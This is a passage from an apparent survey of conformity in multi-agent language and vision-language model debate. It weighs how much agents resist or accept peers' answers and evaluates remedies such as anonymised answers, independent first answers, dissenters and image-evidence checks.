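Reflection, the strongest earlier method, lost almost two points of Receptivity for each point of Resistance it gained. It therefore raises accuracy only if right agents face wrong groups nearly twice as often as wrong agents face right groups. In EAGLE's pilot study on MMVP, the lone agent was right in 51 of the 108 cases where the agents split two to one, and the other two were right in 57. At the rates measured on MMLU, Reflection would preserve about four correct answers in these cases but prevent about nine corrections. Those rates come from text models, so the estimate is rough, but it shows how reducing conformity can lower accuracy.

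Reasoning before answering improved Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6 on MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. Neither measure changed clearly on subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that a model needs evidence from outside the exchange to tell right peers from wrong ones, and that more instructions to stand firm won't provide that evidence.

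### Remedies

One remedy is to hide who wrote each answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) extend their earlier model of debate, in which each observed answer adds to an agent's weight on it. An agent's own answer now adds w(self) and a peer's adds w(peer). When the two disagree, the probability of adopting the peer's answer minus the probability of keeping one's own is

(a(peer) − a(self) + w(peer) − w(self)) / A,

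where a(peer) and a(self) are the agent's earlier weights on the two answers, and *A* is its total weight after the update. Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on its own answer and 2 on its peer's. If its own answer adds 1 and the peer's adds 3, the total is 9 and the difference is (2 − 3 + 3 − 1)/9 ≈ 0.11, so the agent is more likely to switch. If both add 1, the difference is −1/7 ≈ −0.14, and it is more likely to keep its answer.

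Removing the labels "self" and "peer" should make the two additions equal. For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, removing them reduced the difference from 0.608 to 0.024. This shows that the model no longer favoured its peer, but not that it chose the right answer more often. Hiding names also can't stop the effect of repeated text, which Hu and Qu measured without any speaker. In a mixed group, it would remove useful information about which model is more reliable.

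Independent first answers are standard in debate, but they don't reliably stop an agent from giving up a correct answer later. In the two-turn version of *Talked Out of the Truth*, where each model had its own correct reasoning in context, Claude yielded more often than in the one-turn version and Grok yielded much less often. The main benefit of independent first answers is that the system can record them before agents face any peer pressure.

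They also make a correct dissenter more likely if the agents differ. One correct dissenter lowered yielding on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3% in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, and by 54 to 73 points in Kumarappan and Mujoo's. But no one can appoint a correct dissenter without knowing the answer, and Devil's Advocate shows that a dissenter with another wrong answer helps little.

The most promising remedy for VLMs is to require image evidence before an agent changes its answer, because the image comes from outside the debate. EAGLE's revision prompt already requires this. However, the ClockQA results suggest that a written description is weak evidence if the agent writes it with the suggested answer in its prompt. A safer check would use narrow questions like LookBack's, answered without the disputed reasoning in the prompt. In the dinner table example, a fresh copy of the VLM could list the cutlery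 at the place by the window without being told whether the other agents had counted three forks or four. None of these experiments measures how such a check affects both Resistance and Receptivity in a VLM debate.
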